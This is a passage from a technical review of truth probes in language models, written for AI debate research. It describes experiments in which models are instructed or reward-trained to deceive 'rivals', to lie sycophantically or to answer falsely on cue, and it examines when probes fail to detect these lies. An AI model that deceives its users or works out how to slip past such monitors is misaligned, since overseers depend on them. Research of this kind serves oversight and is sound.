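Poulis and colleagues also tested probes on harder tasks than negation, such as judging "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe fitted on plain city sentences at layer 25 did well on negations and on two claims joined by "and", but much worse on counting. The activations still held some information about whether the counting sentences were true. A probe fitted on the five-city sentences had an AUROC of 0.82 on them, compared with 0.57 for a probe fitted on a two-city version. Harder arithmetic caused similar failures.

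Even a short instruction can change the truth direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a city sentence, the direction in many layers was nearly perpendicular to the one found without the instruction. Probes fitted without the instruction lost much of their accuracy in some of these layers. This matters for debate research because debaters' prompts contain much longer instructions.

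In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built five sets of statements that were true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, within a work of fiction (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), or as descriptions of ethical behaviour. For each set, they trained a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's layer 33 activations, averaged over each statement's tokens. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and also worked well on the other kinds.

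The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. To test sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a certain answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched from its original answer to the user's.

In a test called expectation-inverted lying, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement then does what the user wants, so they labelled the true statements as lies. On these labels, a probe that perfectly tracked truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked compliance would have an AUROC of 1. The probes scored near 0.55, so they tracked neither well. Once the prompt asked for dishonesty, they mostly failed to detect the truth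 signal they had found in ordinary statements. This is a concern because a debater assigned a false position is in a similar situation.

Yet a single probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Its training data included both kinds of lying, so this does not show that it would work on a new kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe fitted on one kind of statement picks up a mixture. This is a reason to train probes on varied data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used more than 40 datasets, and Ying and colleagues report that this gave robust transfer, whereas probes from single datasets lost about 25% of their accuracy.

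How well a single direction works also depends on which facts the model can produce. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that the gap between a full linear probe and a single truth axis widens as the share of facts the model cannot produce grows. This is another reason to drop claims about such facts before fitting a probe or a direction.

Ying and colleagues compared base models with chat models, which have had further training. Probes fitted on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethics) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. The separation between sycophancy and other falsehoods was therefore already substantial before the further training and grew during it.

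They also give a warning about comparing directions. The ordinary angle between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version that takes the covariance Σ of the test activations into account explained 98%:

similarity = (*w*_A · Σ*w*_B) / √((*w*_A · Σ*w*_A)(*w*_B · Σ*w*_B))

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Two probes can point in quite different directions and still rank sentences similarly, because the activations barely vary along most of their thousands of dimensions. Poulis and colleagues found directions at right angles, which would be weak evidence on its own, but they also found a loss of accuracy.

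Steering worked less well than in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama 8B's activations while it chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to factual questions. Most of the specialised directions helped slightly, but the general one made the model slightly worse. So the direction that is best for monitoring many kinds of statement may have little to do with how the model answers questions.

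### Truth or plausibility

Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection, beyond the failure on negations, is that a probe may detect some other property that coincides with truth in the labeled data. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, and most of these are also widely believed, easy to verify and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would pass the usual tests. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because any statement people can label confidently is likely to have these other properties too. CCS doesn't solve the problem, since it checks only for coherence, which is not unique to truth.

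A probe that tracks plausibility instead of truth would be a serious problem in a debate, because a debater tries to make its claim sound plausible. A more persuasive argument for New York would raise the false claim's score, and the researcher might conclude that the model's representation of truth had changed.

Marks and Tegmark can answer one version of the objection, that probes track how probable the text is. Across their negated city sentences, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates the false ending "France" as the most likely country. They also fitted probes to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true sentences tended to be improbable, while the best truth probes generalised well.

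Marks and Tegmark's steering results fit this reply less well. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction found from likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 in making false Spanish translations look true, close to the 0.77 for the direction found from affirmative city sentences. They suspect this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the translation sentences. If so, that dataset is poorly suited to telling the two apart.

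Language models may learn to represent truth because it helps them predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. Separating the two helped the model predict what came next, and it developed a linear truth signal. But the same reasoning applies to other properties that cluster in text. For example, conspiracy theories also tend to appear together, so a model could benefit from tracking the type of source.

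Another reply is to measure how much the wording alone gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting a probe's result as a share of the room between a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg defines this for explained variance, but the idea also applies to AUROC. If a classifier given only the words has an AUROC of 0.80 and the probe has 0.95, the probe closes 75% of the gap between 0.80 and the maximum of 1. Measured from chance (0.50) instead, the same probe would close 90% of the gap. When Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on truth, the text alone largely explained some of their claims but not others.

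These replies make it unlikely that good truth probes only detect probable text. They are much weaker evidence against the possibility that the probes detect commonly believed statements, and Marks and Tegmark say that their data cannot separate common belief from truth. A researcher could test this with popular misconceptions that the model rejects when asked neutrally, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. If the probe scores these misconceptions low and the less familiar corrections high, it must detect more than common belief.

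### Default choices for probing an argument

A sensible training set for studying assigned positions has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements on many topics. It should include some popular misconceptions, but only claims that the model can correctly label as true or false. Some statements should appear inside debate-style prompts, because instructions can change the direction. The assigned answer should be true in half of these prompts and false in the other half, or the probe may learn to detect the assigned answer instead of the truth.

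The difference of means is a good method to try first because it is simple and did well in the steering experiments. Regularised logistic regression can serve as a check. If only logistic regression works, truth is probably readable but mixed with something else. The researcher should fit both at every layer, then choose a layer by testing them on statements about separate topics, including negations. Middle layers are the most likely to work, but the best layer number will vary between models. The researcher should fix the choice before looking at any debates, because with dozens of layers available, one will probably show the hoped-for result.

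Choosing the token position at which to read the probe takes more thought for an argument than for a single sentence. Most sentences in a good argument for New York may be true, such as those about its cold winters and heavy snow, so averaging the probe's score over the whole argument would mostly measure the truth of the evidence. A better default is to add the disputed claim at the end, in fixed wording, and read the score at its full stop. This method still needs testing on transcripts of realistic length, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer ones.

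A long transcript may also raise or lower every score, which would make a cut-off chosen on single sentences useless. To correct for this, the researcher can run the same transcript twice, ending it once with "Rome is farther north than New York City" and once with "New York City is farther north than Rome", and subtract the second score from the first. Any shift that affects both endings equally cancels out. If the scores are 3.1 and 2.4, for example, a cut-off at zero would label both claims true, but the claim that Rome is farther north still scores 0.7 higher.

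## Telling the truth apart from the answer the task calls for

Researchers usually fit truth probes on contexts in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so the true answer is also the prescribed answer, the one the task calls for. When someone neutrally asks a model whether Rome or New York is farther north, "Rome" is both the true answer and the prescribed one. A probe fitted on such questions may have found a direction for what is true, a direction for what the model is supposed to say, or a blend of the two. The labels can't distinguish these possibilities, because labeling answers by truth or by prescription gives the same labels for every question.

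When the model has to defend New York, the true answer is still Rome, but the prescribed answer is now New York. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer will score the New York claim high, and a researcher who mistakes it for a truth probe may conclude that the model no longer represents the claim as false. Jayabahu calls it *perfect aliasing* when the labels for the true and prescribed answers always match, and uses a simple game to show how misleading this can be.

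### Allies, rivals and a changing code

Each round of the game starts with a system prompt that contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so two rounds that differ in a single word can require opposite answers.

If the model replied with the digit itself, a probe could succeed by detecting that the model was about to write "1". To prevent this, the user's message contains a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter. The letters and their meanings change at random every round. With this code and a secret bit of 1, the labels are:

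| | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

Some models were told to deceive rivals. Others learned to do so through reinforcement learning, earning 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival, and losing 1 point for deceiving an ally and 2 for telling a rival the truth. With equal numbers of allies and rivals, a model averages 1.25 points a round if it deceives every rival and no allies, −0.5 if it always tells the truth, and 0.25 if it always lies.

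Jayabahu recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and fitted logistic regression probes to predict the true bit from it. He fitted the "ally-fitted" probes on ally rounds only and the "mixed-fitted" probes on ally and rival rounds together. Jayabahu then tested how well both kinds rank new rival rounds by the true bit.

### Why the two AUROCs add up to one

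If a researcher fits one probe to predict the true bit and another to predict the prescribed answer, both on ally rounds, the two probes get the same weights, because the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every ally round.

Now apply that probe to rival rounds. Let *s*₁ be its score on a random rival round in which the true bit is 1, and *s*₀ its score on one in which the true bit is 0. As a measure of truth, its AUROC, counting ties as half, is

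AUROC(truth) = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

On rival rounds, the prescribed answer is 0 whenever the true bit is 1, and the reverse. As a measure of the prescribed answer, the same probe therefore has to rank the rounds the other way:

AUROC(prescribed) = P(*s*₀ > *s*₁) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

Added together, the right-hand sides cover every possible outcome exactly once, so the two AUROCs sum to 1.

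For example, suppose two rival rounds with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. The truth-1 round scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The other three pairs are in the right order for the prescribed answer, so the AUROC for that answer is 0.75.

This result depends only on the labels, so it would hold for any model. Jayabahu confirmed it at 751 combinations of model and layer, but this only checks that the code works. Because of this result, a researcher could describe the same 0.25 either as a failed truth probe or as a fairly good probe for the prescribed answer. The ally rounds give no reason to prefer either description.

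### Mixed fitting

A probe fitted only on ally rounds may pick up both truth and the prescribed answer. If the prescribed answer has the stronger effect on the activations, the probe ranks rival rounds backwards. Adding rival rounds with truth labels can separate the two, just as adding negated sentences does for a probe fitted only on affirmative ones. With equal numbers of ally and rival rounds, the prescribed answer cancels out of the difference of means, leaving only truth.

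After reward training, Gemma-2-9B deceived the rival in every round. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probes had an average AUROC of 0.006 across three training runs, while the mixed-fitted probes scored 1.000 in all three. A researcher who saw only the ally-fitted score might well have concluded that training had taught the model to hide the truth.

| Model | Source of the behaviour | Rivals deceived | Ally-fitted AUROC | Mixed-fitted AUROC |
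|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward training | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward training, larger updates | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward training, revised rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward training, constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
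| Mistral-7B | Reward training, constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models never learned the intended strategy. They told every rival the same bit, whatever the truth, and so deceived about half of them by coincidence. The task still called for the opposite of the truth, but these models didn't follow that rule, and their probes fitted on ally rounds mostly ranked rival rounds correctly. This suggests that the reversed probes follow the answer the model is about to give rather than the answer the task prescribes. But when a model always does what the task prescribes, the two answers are the same. Rounds in which the model makes a mistake could distinguish them, but Jayabahu doesn't report that comparison.

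The reversal also depends on the layer. In Gemma, the mixed-fitted probe was perfect from layer 4 of 42 onwards. The ally-fitted probe also worked well in the early layers, but fell to 0.008 by layer 27 in one run. A model that first carries the bit forward and later prepares its reply would produce this pattern. Jayabahu notes that Alex Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 in models trained to answer untruthfully in certain contexts. Probes fitted where those models were truthful usually gave the correct answer in the middle layers, but sometimes followed the model's output in later ones.

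In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the mixed-fitted and ally-fitted probe directions at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59, so a mixed-fitted probe is not just an ally-fitted probe with its sign flipped. A flipped probe would give a cosine of −1, and would rank rival rounds correctly and ally rounds backwards. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed-fitted probes' AUROCs on new ally rounds, so it isn't certain that they work equally well for both roles.

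The comparison is also uneven, because the mixed-fitted probes learned from 700 rounds and the ally-fitted ones from about 350. A fairer test would fit the mixed probes on, say, 175 rounds of each kind. The results show that the true bit is still readable, but we can't tell from them how much of the improvement comes from separating truth from the prescribed answer. More ally rounds could not have separated the two, because they match in every ally round.

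A difference in probe scores between a reward-trained and an instructed Llama-3.1-8B gives little reason to think that reward training hides the truth in a way that instructions do not. In a version of the game without the letter code, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on the reward-trained model and at least 0.985 on the instructed one. But the instructed model was also worse at the game, deceiving only 73.5% of rivals. In eight matched pairs of Gemma and Qwen models that all played perfectly, the probe scored 0.000 on both the reward-trained and the instructed models.

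### One probe for every prompt or a new one for each

A researcher comparing prompts can fit a new probe for each or use one frozen probe for all of them. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. A single probe fitted on one reference wording had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. Probes fitted anew on ally rounds for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival rounds, and the low scores made it look as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth.

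The refitted and frozen probes differed most under the strongest wording, which told the model to lie to every rival. On the same rival rounds, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both classified new ally rounds perfectly, so the usual check on held-out data did not distinguish them. Differences in behaviour don't explain the spread in refitted scores, because under another wording the model deceived almost the same share of rivals (80.3% against 80.5%) and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

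When many directions separate the ally rounds equally well, small differences in the data can probably determine which one the fitting procedure picks. Directions fitted to slightly different data may then give completely different results on the rival rounds. The same could happen when a researcher refits a probe at successive checkpoints of a model in training.

A frozen probe can fail on a new task even when the information is still readable. Jayabahu took mixed-fitted probes from the game described above and applied them, unchanged, to a version in which the model had to work out the bit. On the reward-trained Gemma, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000. A refitted probe tests whether the information is readable at all, and a frozen one tests whether it is still readable along the old direction. It therefore makes sense to report both,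 using mixed fitting for each.

### When the model has to work out the bit

In the main game, the system prompt states the secret bit, so a probe with perfect accuracy may only be detecting a copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts that define the bit by a comparison instead. For example, the bit is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q, and 0 otherwise. P holds 74 items and Q holds 21, so the bit is 0.

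The bit depends on which queue is longer and whether the rule uses "more" or "fewer". If P is longer, the bit is 1 under "more" and 0 under "fewer". If Q is longer, these values are swapped. No weighted sum of these two facts gives the right bit in all four cases, so a linear probe can't compute the bit from them alone.

In a Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive rivals, separate probes decoded both facts perfectly at layers 8 and 16, but a truth probe fitted on mixed data was still near chance at those layers and reached 1.000 by layer 24. A stated bit was readable at layer 4. The delay suggests that the model combines the two facts in its middle layers and that the probe detects the result. A frozen probe also worked on comparisons with different subjects and wording, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

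However, this Gemma deceived only 54.5% of rivals and gave allies the correct answer only 73.3% of the time. Its ally-fitted probe was also much less clearly reversed, scoring between 0.374 and 0.551. Three attempts to train models to deceive reliably about an inferred bit failed. The most striking result, in which a trained model deceives reliably while its ally-fitted probe is reversed and its mixed-fitted probe is perfect, therefore comes only from games where the prompt states the bit. Neither version of the game tests whether these findings hold when a model has to recall facts from its training, as it does when arguing about the geography of Rome and New York.

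### A good readout but a weak lever

Jayabahu also tested whether pushing activations along the probes' directions changed the models' answers. The size of each push is relative to the median length of the activation vectors at that layer.

In the reward-trained Gemma, pushes of up to 1.35 times this length along the mixed-fitted direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. Pushes changed the instructed Gemma's answers more. In its rival rounds with a true bit of 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% across pushes along the mixed-fitted direction, and from 16% to 93% along the ally-fitted one. The mixed-fitted direction is the better measure of truth, but pushing along it had less influence on the model's answers.

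This would make sense if the ally-fitted direction mainly reflects the answer the model is about to give, but the experiment can't confirm that. Each push was the same in every round, whether the true bit was 0 or 1, so a direction that only makes the model more likely to answer "1" would also make it more truthful whenever the bit is 1. When the bit was 0, no push along the mixed-fitted direction made the instructed Gemma tell a single rival the truth.

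Deleting a direction barely changed the models' answers, but this was no more informative, because a new probe could still read the bit perfectly from the remaining activations. Copying the whole activation vector from an ally round into a matching rival round flipped at least 95% of answers in Gemma and Qwen models that played perfectly, but only 50.5% to 61% in the less reliable instructed Llama. This shows that something at that point in the network affects the answer, but the copied vector carries the user's role and the planned answer as well as the bit, so the test doesn't isolate the bit's effect.

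Marks and Tegmark's much stronger steering results don't contradict this. Their prompts asked the model to label statements as true or false, so the truth signal was directly relevant to the answer. In the game, the model has to turn the truth into its opposite before answering a rival, and late steering towards the truth may have little effect on that reversal.

### The same problem with real facts

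A one-letter game is very different from an argument, but von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with other tasks in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B has to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers supply two replies. One gives 13 in round brackets, which is correct but breaks the rule, and the other gives 11 in square brackets, which is wrong but follows it. A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation sentences, including negations, had an AUROC of 0.070, and a version adapted to chat scored 0.105. Both probes nearly always ranked the wrong answer in square brackets above the right answer in round brackets.

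The researchers then added yes-or-no questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt might tell the model to answer "No" to every question before the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data included both "Yes" and "No" replies, labelled by whether they were correct. This is another form of mixed fitting, and it raised the AUROC on the brackets test to 1.000. The result was the same when the researchers used only cities and translations, so the gain didn't depend on adding chemistry.

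The extra questions also helped with full sentences about real facts. von Klinski and colleagues had models answer as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed a true and a false answer to each question after the same character prompt, so the prompt no longer indicated which answer was true. In Llama, the chat probe scored 0.885 without the extra questions and 0.976 with them. In Gemma 4 31B, it scored 0.215 without them and 0.988 with them.

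Von Klinski and colleagues tested these sentences by inserting them into the conversation. The false ones were replies the model had given in character, but the true ones came from its ordinary assistant role, so the test doesn't show that a model in character would produce the true ones. Passing tests like the brackets one also doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on the character sentences. In Gemma 4, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on three tests for misleading cues but scored 0.171 on the character sentences. The researchers take this as a sign that other confounders remain.

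### Arguing every question from both sides

Debates with assigned sides can supply the data for mixed fitting with little extra work. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, models debate each question twice, swapping sides, because some positions are easier to defend. One of the consultancy methods also has a model argue for each of the two answers in separate conversations. Both designs are meant to make comparisons fairer, but they also make the same model defend the true and the false answer to the same question.

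If the researcher again reads the probe at a fixed claim added to the end, there are four combinations:

| Assigned side | Claim at the end | Is the claim true? | Is it the assigned side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Rome is farther north | Yes | Yes |
| Rome | New York is farther north | No | No |
| New York | Rome is farther north | Yes | No |
| New York | New York is farther north | No | Yes |

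The last two columns are identical if the model only defends Rome, which brings back the problem from the ally rounds, and opposite if it only defends New York. With all four rows in equal numbers, the columns are independent, so knowing whether a claim matches the assigned side doesn't help predict whether it is true.

The test results need to be split in the same way. A probe that only detects the assigned side will have an AUROC of 1 when the model defends true answers and 0 when it defends false ones. Its AUROC over all the conversations together is 0.5, the same as for a probe that detects nothing. A probe that detects truth should have a high AUROC in both halves.

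Both conversations about a question should also go into the same set, either the fitting data or the test data. Otherwise the probe could learn from one conversation that the Rome claim is true and apply that to the other without detecting truth in general.

Debater names and answer order also need balancing. If "Debater A" always defended the true answer, a probe could learn to detect the letter instead of the truth. Khan and colleagues ran debates both ways, swapping which answer came first and which debater argued for it. This serves the same purpose as the changing letter code in the ally-and-rival game.

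Protocols without assigned sides don't produce this balance automatically. In the debate training that Kenton and colleagues describe, the player who solves the problem will usually defend the answer it believes is right. One of the two critic prompts requires the critic to present the strongest evidence against every solution, right or wrong. Under that prompt, the critic sometimes argues against correct solutions but never has to defend an incorrect one. To probe these models, a researcher would have to run extra conversations with assigned sides.

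Mixed fitting may not work as well on arguments as on single letters. Jayabahu did not test it on long-form deception, and a debater writes hundreds of words between reading its assignment and reaching the final claim.

### Confusions that both-sided data cannot remove

Having the model argue both sides of each question separates truth from the assigned position, but not from the model's own opinion. If the researcher keeps only questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, the labels "true" and "what the model takes to be true" will always match, whichever side it defends.

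Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested what happens when a model misjudges whether its own answer is correct. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then judged their answers. The revealing cases were wrong answers that a model confidently endorsed, such as 197 for 14 × 14, and right answers that it confidently rejected.

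Lu used the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers to fit probes on one subject, then tested them on the other. The fitting labels recorded only whether each answer was correct, but in all eight tests the probes tended to score the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874 for this mistaken order). Lu selected questions that each model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

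A probe that tracks the model's own judgement is useful for checking whether a debater still privately rejects its assigned position. But if an overseer used the same probe to find the right answer, it would fail exactly when the model is mistaken.

A probe could also pick up differences in the arguments instead of a representation of truth. True answers often have better evidence, and Carro and colleagues found that models argue differently for positions they hold and positions they don't. Swapping the assigned sides doesn't remove these differences, because they depend on which answer is true. The researcher could include questions on which the false side is easier to argue, as with New York's snowy winters, and check how well a classifier can identify the true side from the text alone. Comparing the probe's readings before the model writes anything and after it has argued would show how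 much of the signal appears only with the argument.

Balancing the sides also can't show whether a probe follows the assigned position or the position the model actually takes, since a model that follows its instructions always takes the assigned one. The debates in which Khan and colleagues' models conceded would be useful for telling these apart.

Finally, mixed fitting requires labels for the true answers in contexts where the model argues for something false. A developer monitoring a model for undetected lies won't have these labels. A debate researcher can get them by choosing questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions that overseers can't answer themselves, so the probe would have to generalize from one kind of question to the other. In the ally-and-rival game, even moving from a stated bit to a simple comparison pushed a frozen mixed-fitted probe below chance.

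## What stays readable when a model answers falsely on instruction or cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier experiment similar to the ally-and-rival game, but with facts and sums instead of a secret bit. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. They then fitted truth probes only on the Alice prompts and checked whether the probes still found the correct answer on the Bob prompts.

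### Models that err only for Bob

Bob's mistakes follow a different rule in each of the 12 datasets, meant to resemble errors a person might plausibly make rather than simply reverse the truth. For example, when asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, the model says yes for Bob if the city is east of Greenwich, so it is right about Rome and wrong about New York. When shown a sum, it accepts a result whose first digit is one too high. Mallen and colleagues trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset.

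They report what share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovers, calculated the same way as Garg's share. The probe's result, the floor and the ceiling are all AUROCs for truth. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts. A probe that only predicts Bob's answers recovers 0% of the gap, and one that identifies the truth as well in Bob's contexts as the ceiling probe does in Alice's recovers 100%.

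The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.89, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. To make the contrast pairs, the researchers appended each of the two possible answers to the prompt in turn, and they gave the probe the activations from both versions. In a harder test, they fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is 75% of the gap.

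The measure becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. In one dataset, the question is whether a city is the capital of its region, and Bob's rule is to say yes for the region's largest city. The models had trouble learning this rule, so in the harder test the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. The best method scored −103%, even though its AUROC was about 0.85. For this reason, Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs across datasets before computing the overall percentages.

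In late layers, supervised probes such as logistic regression sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. The labels could not distinguish the two, because Alice's correct answer was also the answer the model was about to give, as in Jayabahu's ally rounds. Mallen and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing the earliest layer at which a probe achieved 95% of its best improvement over chance on Alice's questions, which requires no labels from Bob's contexts. If the best AUROC is 0.90, for example, the rule selects the first layer to reach 0.88.

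Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without truth labels, rarely copied the model's output. But it recovered only 54% of the gap in the harder test when fitted on Alice's easy questions, and 15% when fitted on all the questions, including Bob's. This makes the method much less appealing, since its main advantage is that it can be fitted on questions nobody can label.

Despite the late-layer failures, the truth was still readable in the final layer. Probes fitted with correct labels directly on Bob's contexts reached an AUROC of 0.862 there on hard questions, compared with 0.867 for Alice.

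Most of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which learns a small adjustment to the weights instead of changing them all freely. With full fine-tuning, the best method recovered 69% of the gap in the harder test, compared with 76% for LoRA on the same models. Training also rewarded correct answers whenever Alice appeared, so representing the truth remained useful throughout. A model never rewarded for correct answers might not retain that representation as well.

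### Three instructions, unevenly obeyed

A model can be made to answer falsely without fine-tuning. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models a statement and asked for a one-word verdict, "True" or "False". A truthful prompt told the model to be honest and assess the statement correctly, a deceptive one told it to be dishonest and assess it incorrectly, and a neutral one only asked for an assessment. The statements included the familiar ones about cities and Spanish words, their negations, combinations with "and" or "or", number comparisons, and two larger, messier collections of claims.

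Long and colleagues report large differences in how often the models followed the deceptive instruction, although they write that all of them followed it readily. A model that always obeyed would get 0% right under the deceptive prompt.

| Model | Neutral, affirmative statements | Deceptive, affirmative statements | Deceptive, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% | 32% |
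| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 60% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 79% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% | 61% |

Only the first two models, the ones Long and colleagues went on to probe, reversed most of their answers on affirmative statements. Scores near 50% are hard to interpret because a model that answers "False" to everything scores 50% on a balanced set without reversing anything.

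For each prompt, the researchers fitted logistic regression and TTPD, the method that allows for negation, to every layer's activations at the last token before the answer. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma under all three prompts. On 14 held-out datasets, TTPD's accuracy at layer 16 in Llama was 83% for the truthful prompt, 86% for the neutral one and 79% for the deceptive one. At layer 21 in Gemma, it was between 83% and 85%. Logistic regression was less accurate, at 70% to 77% in the same layers.

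### Does the factual signal survive?

Long and colleagues argue that the model must keep the fact and change the answer later, because a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. The conclusion may be right, but this argument doesn't establish it.

The probes predict the instructed answer, not the truth. Under the deceptive prompt the two are opposites, so flipping the probe's scores turns it into an equally good truth probe. Success there therefore does show that truth is readable. (If the labels were the answers the model actually gave, this would hold only for a model that always obeyed.)

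But the researchers fitted a separate probe for each prompt, so the results don't show that the three probes share a boundary. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0) under the truthful prompt. The deceptive prompt could leave them there, turn them by 90 degrees or swap them:

| True and false statements under the deceptive prompt | AUROC for truth, new probe | AUROC for truth, probe from the truthful prompt |
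|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Separately fitted probes succeed in every row. If a single boundary predicted the instructed answer under all the prompts, the result would match the last row, in which the direction tracks the answer rather than the fact.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that truth stays readable. It also used Gemma-2-9B and the deceptive prompt, but labelled the statements by truth. At layer 20, a TTPD direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, while only 40% of the model's answers were correct. In one sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times, so most of its errors came from accepting false statements. A probe that only followed these answers could not have come close to an AUROC of 0.98.

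Deleting this direction changed 18% of the answers, so it had some influence on them, but that doesn't show that the model was hiding an honest answer. Removing 16 components that mattered to both the probe and the output changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### What the shifts in sparse features measure

Those components came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary:

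*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and the feature's activation, *f*, sets how much of it to add. Most *f* values are zero for any given input, which makes the few active features easier to interpret than thousands of raw activations. The autoencoder for Gemma has 16,384 features per layer.

Long and colleagues averaged the features over all the statements in a dataset, then compared the averages for different prompts by distance, cosine similarity and overlap. Overlap is the number of features active under both prompts divided by the number active under at least one. For the truthful and neutral prompts, cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 and overlap above 0.80 in every layer. For the truthful and deceptive prompts, both dropped sharply in Llama between layers 10 and 16.

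The deceptive instruction changes the model's internal state, but these measures can't show how it affects the model's representation of truth. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and the deceptive prompt swaps the two. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the feature averages 2 under either prompt, so a complete reversal would leave all three measures unchanged. Conversely, a feature that responds to the word "dishonest" in the prompt would change the measures even if the representation of truth stayed the same.

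Long and colleagues also found features that were active almost only under one prompt, which they describe as a compact "honesty subspace". Such features could help detect a dishonest instruction, but that is a different task from reading whether a statement is true.

### The direction reverses in later layers

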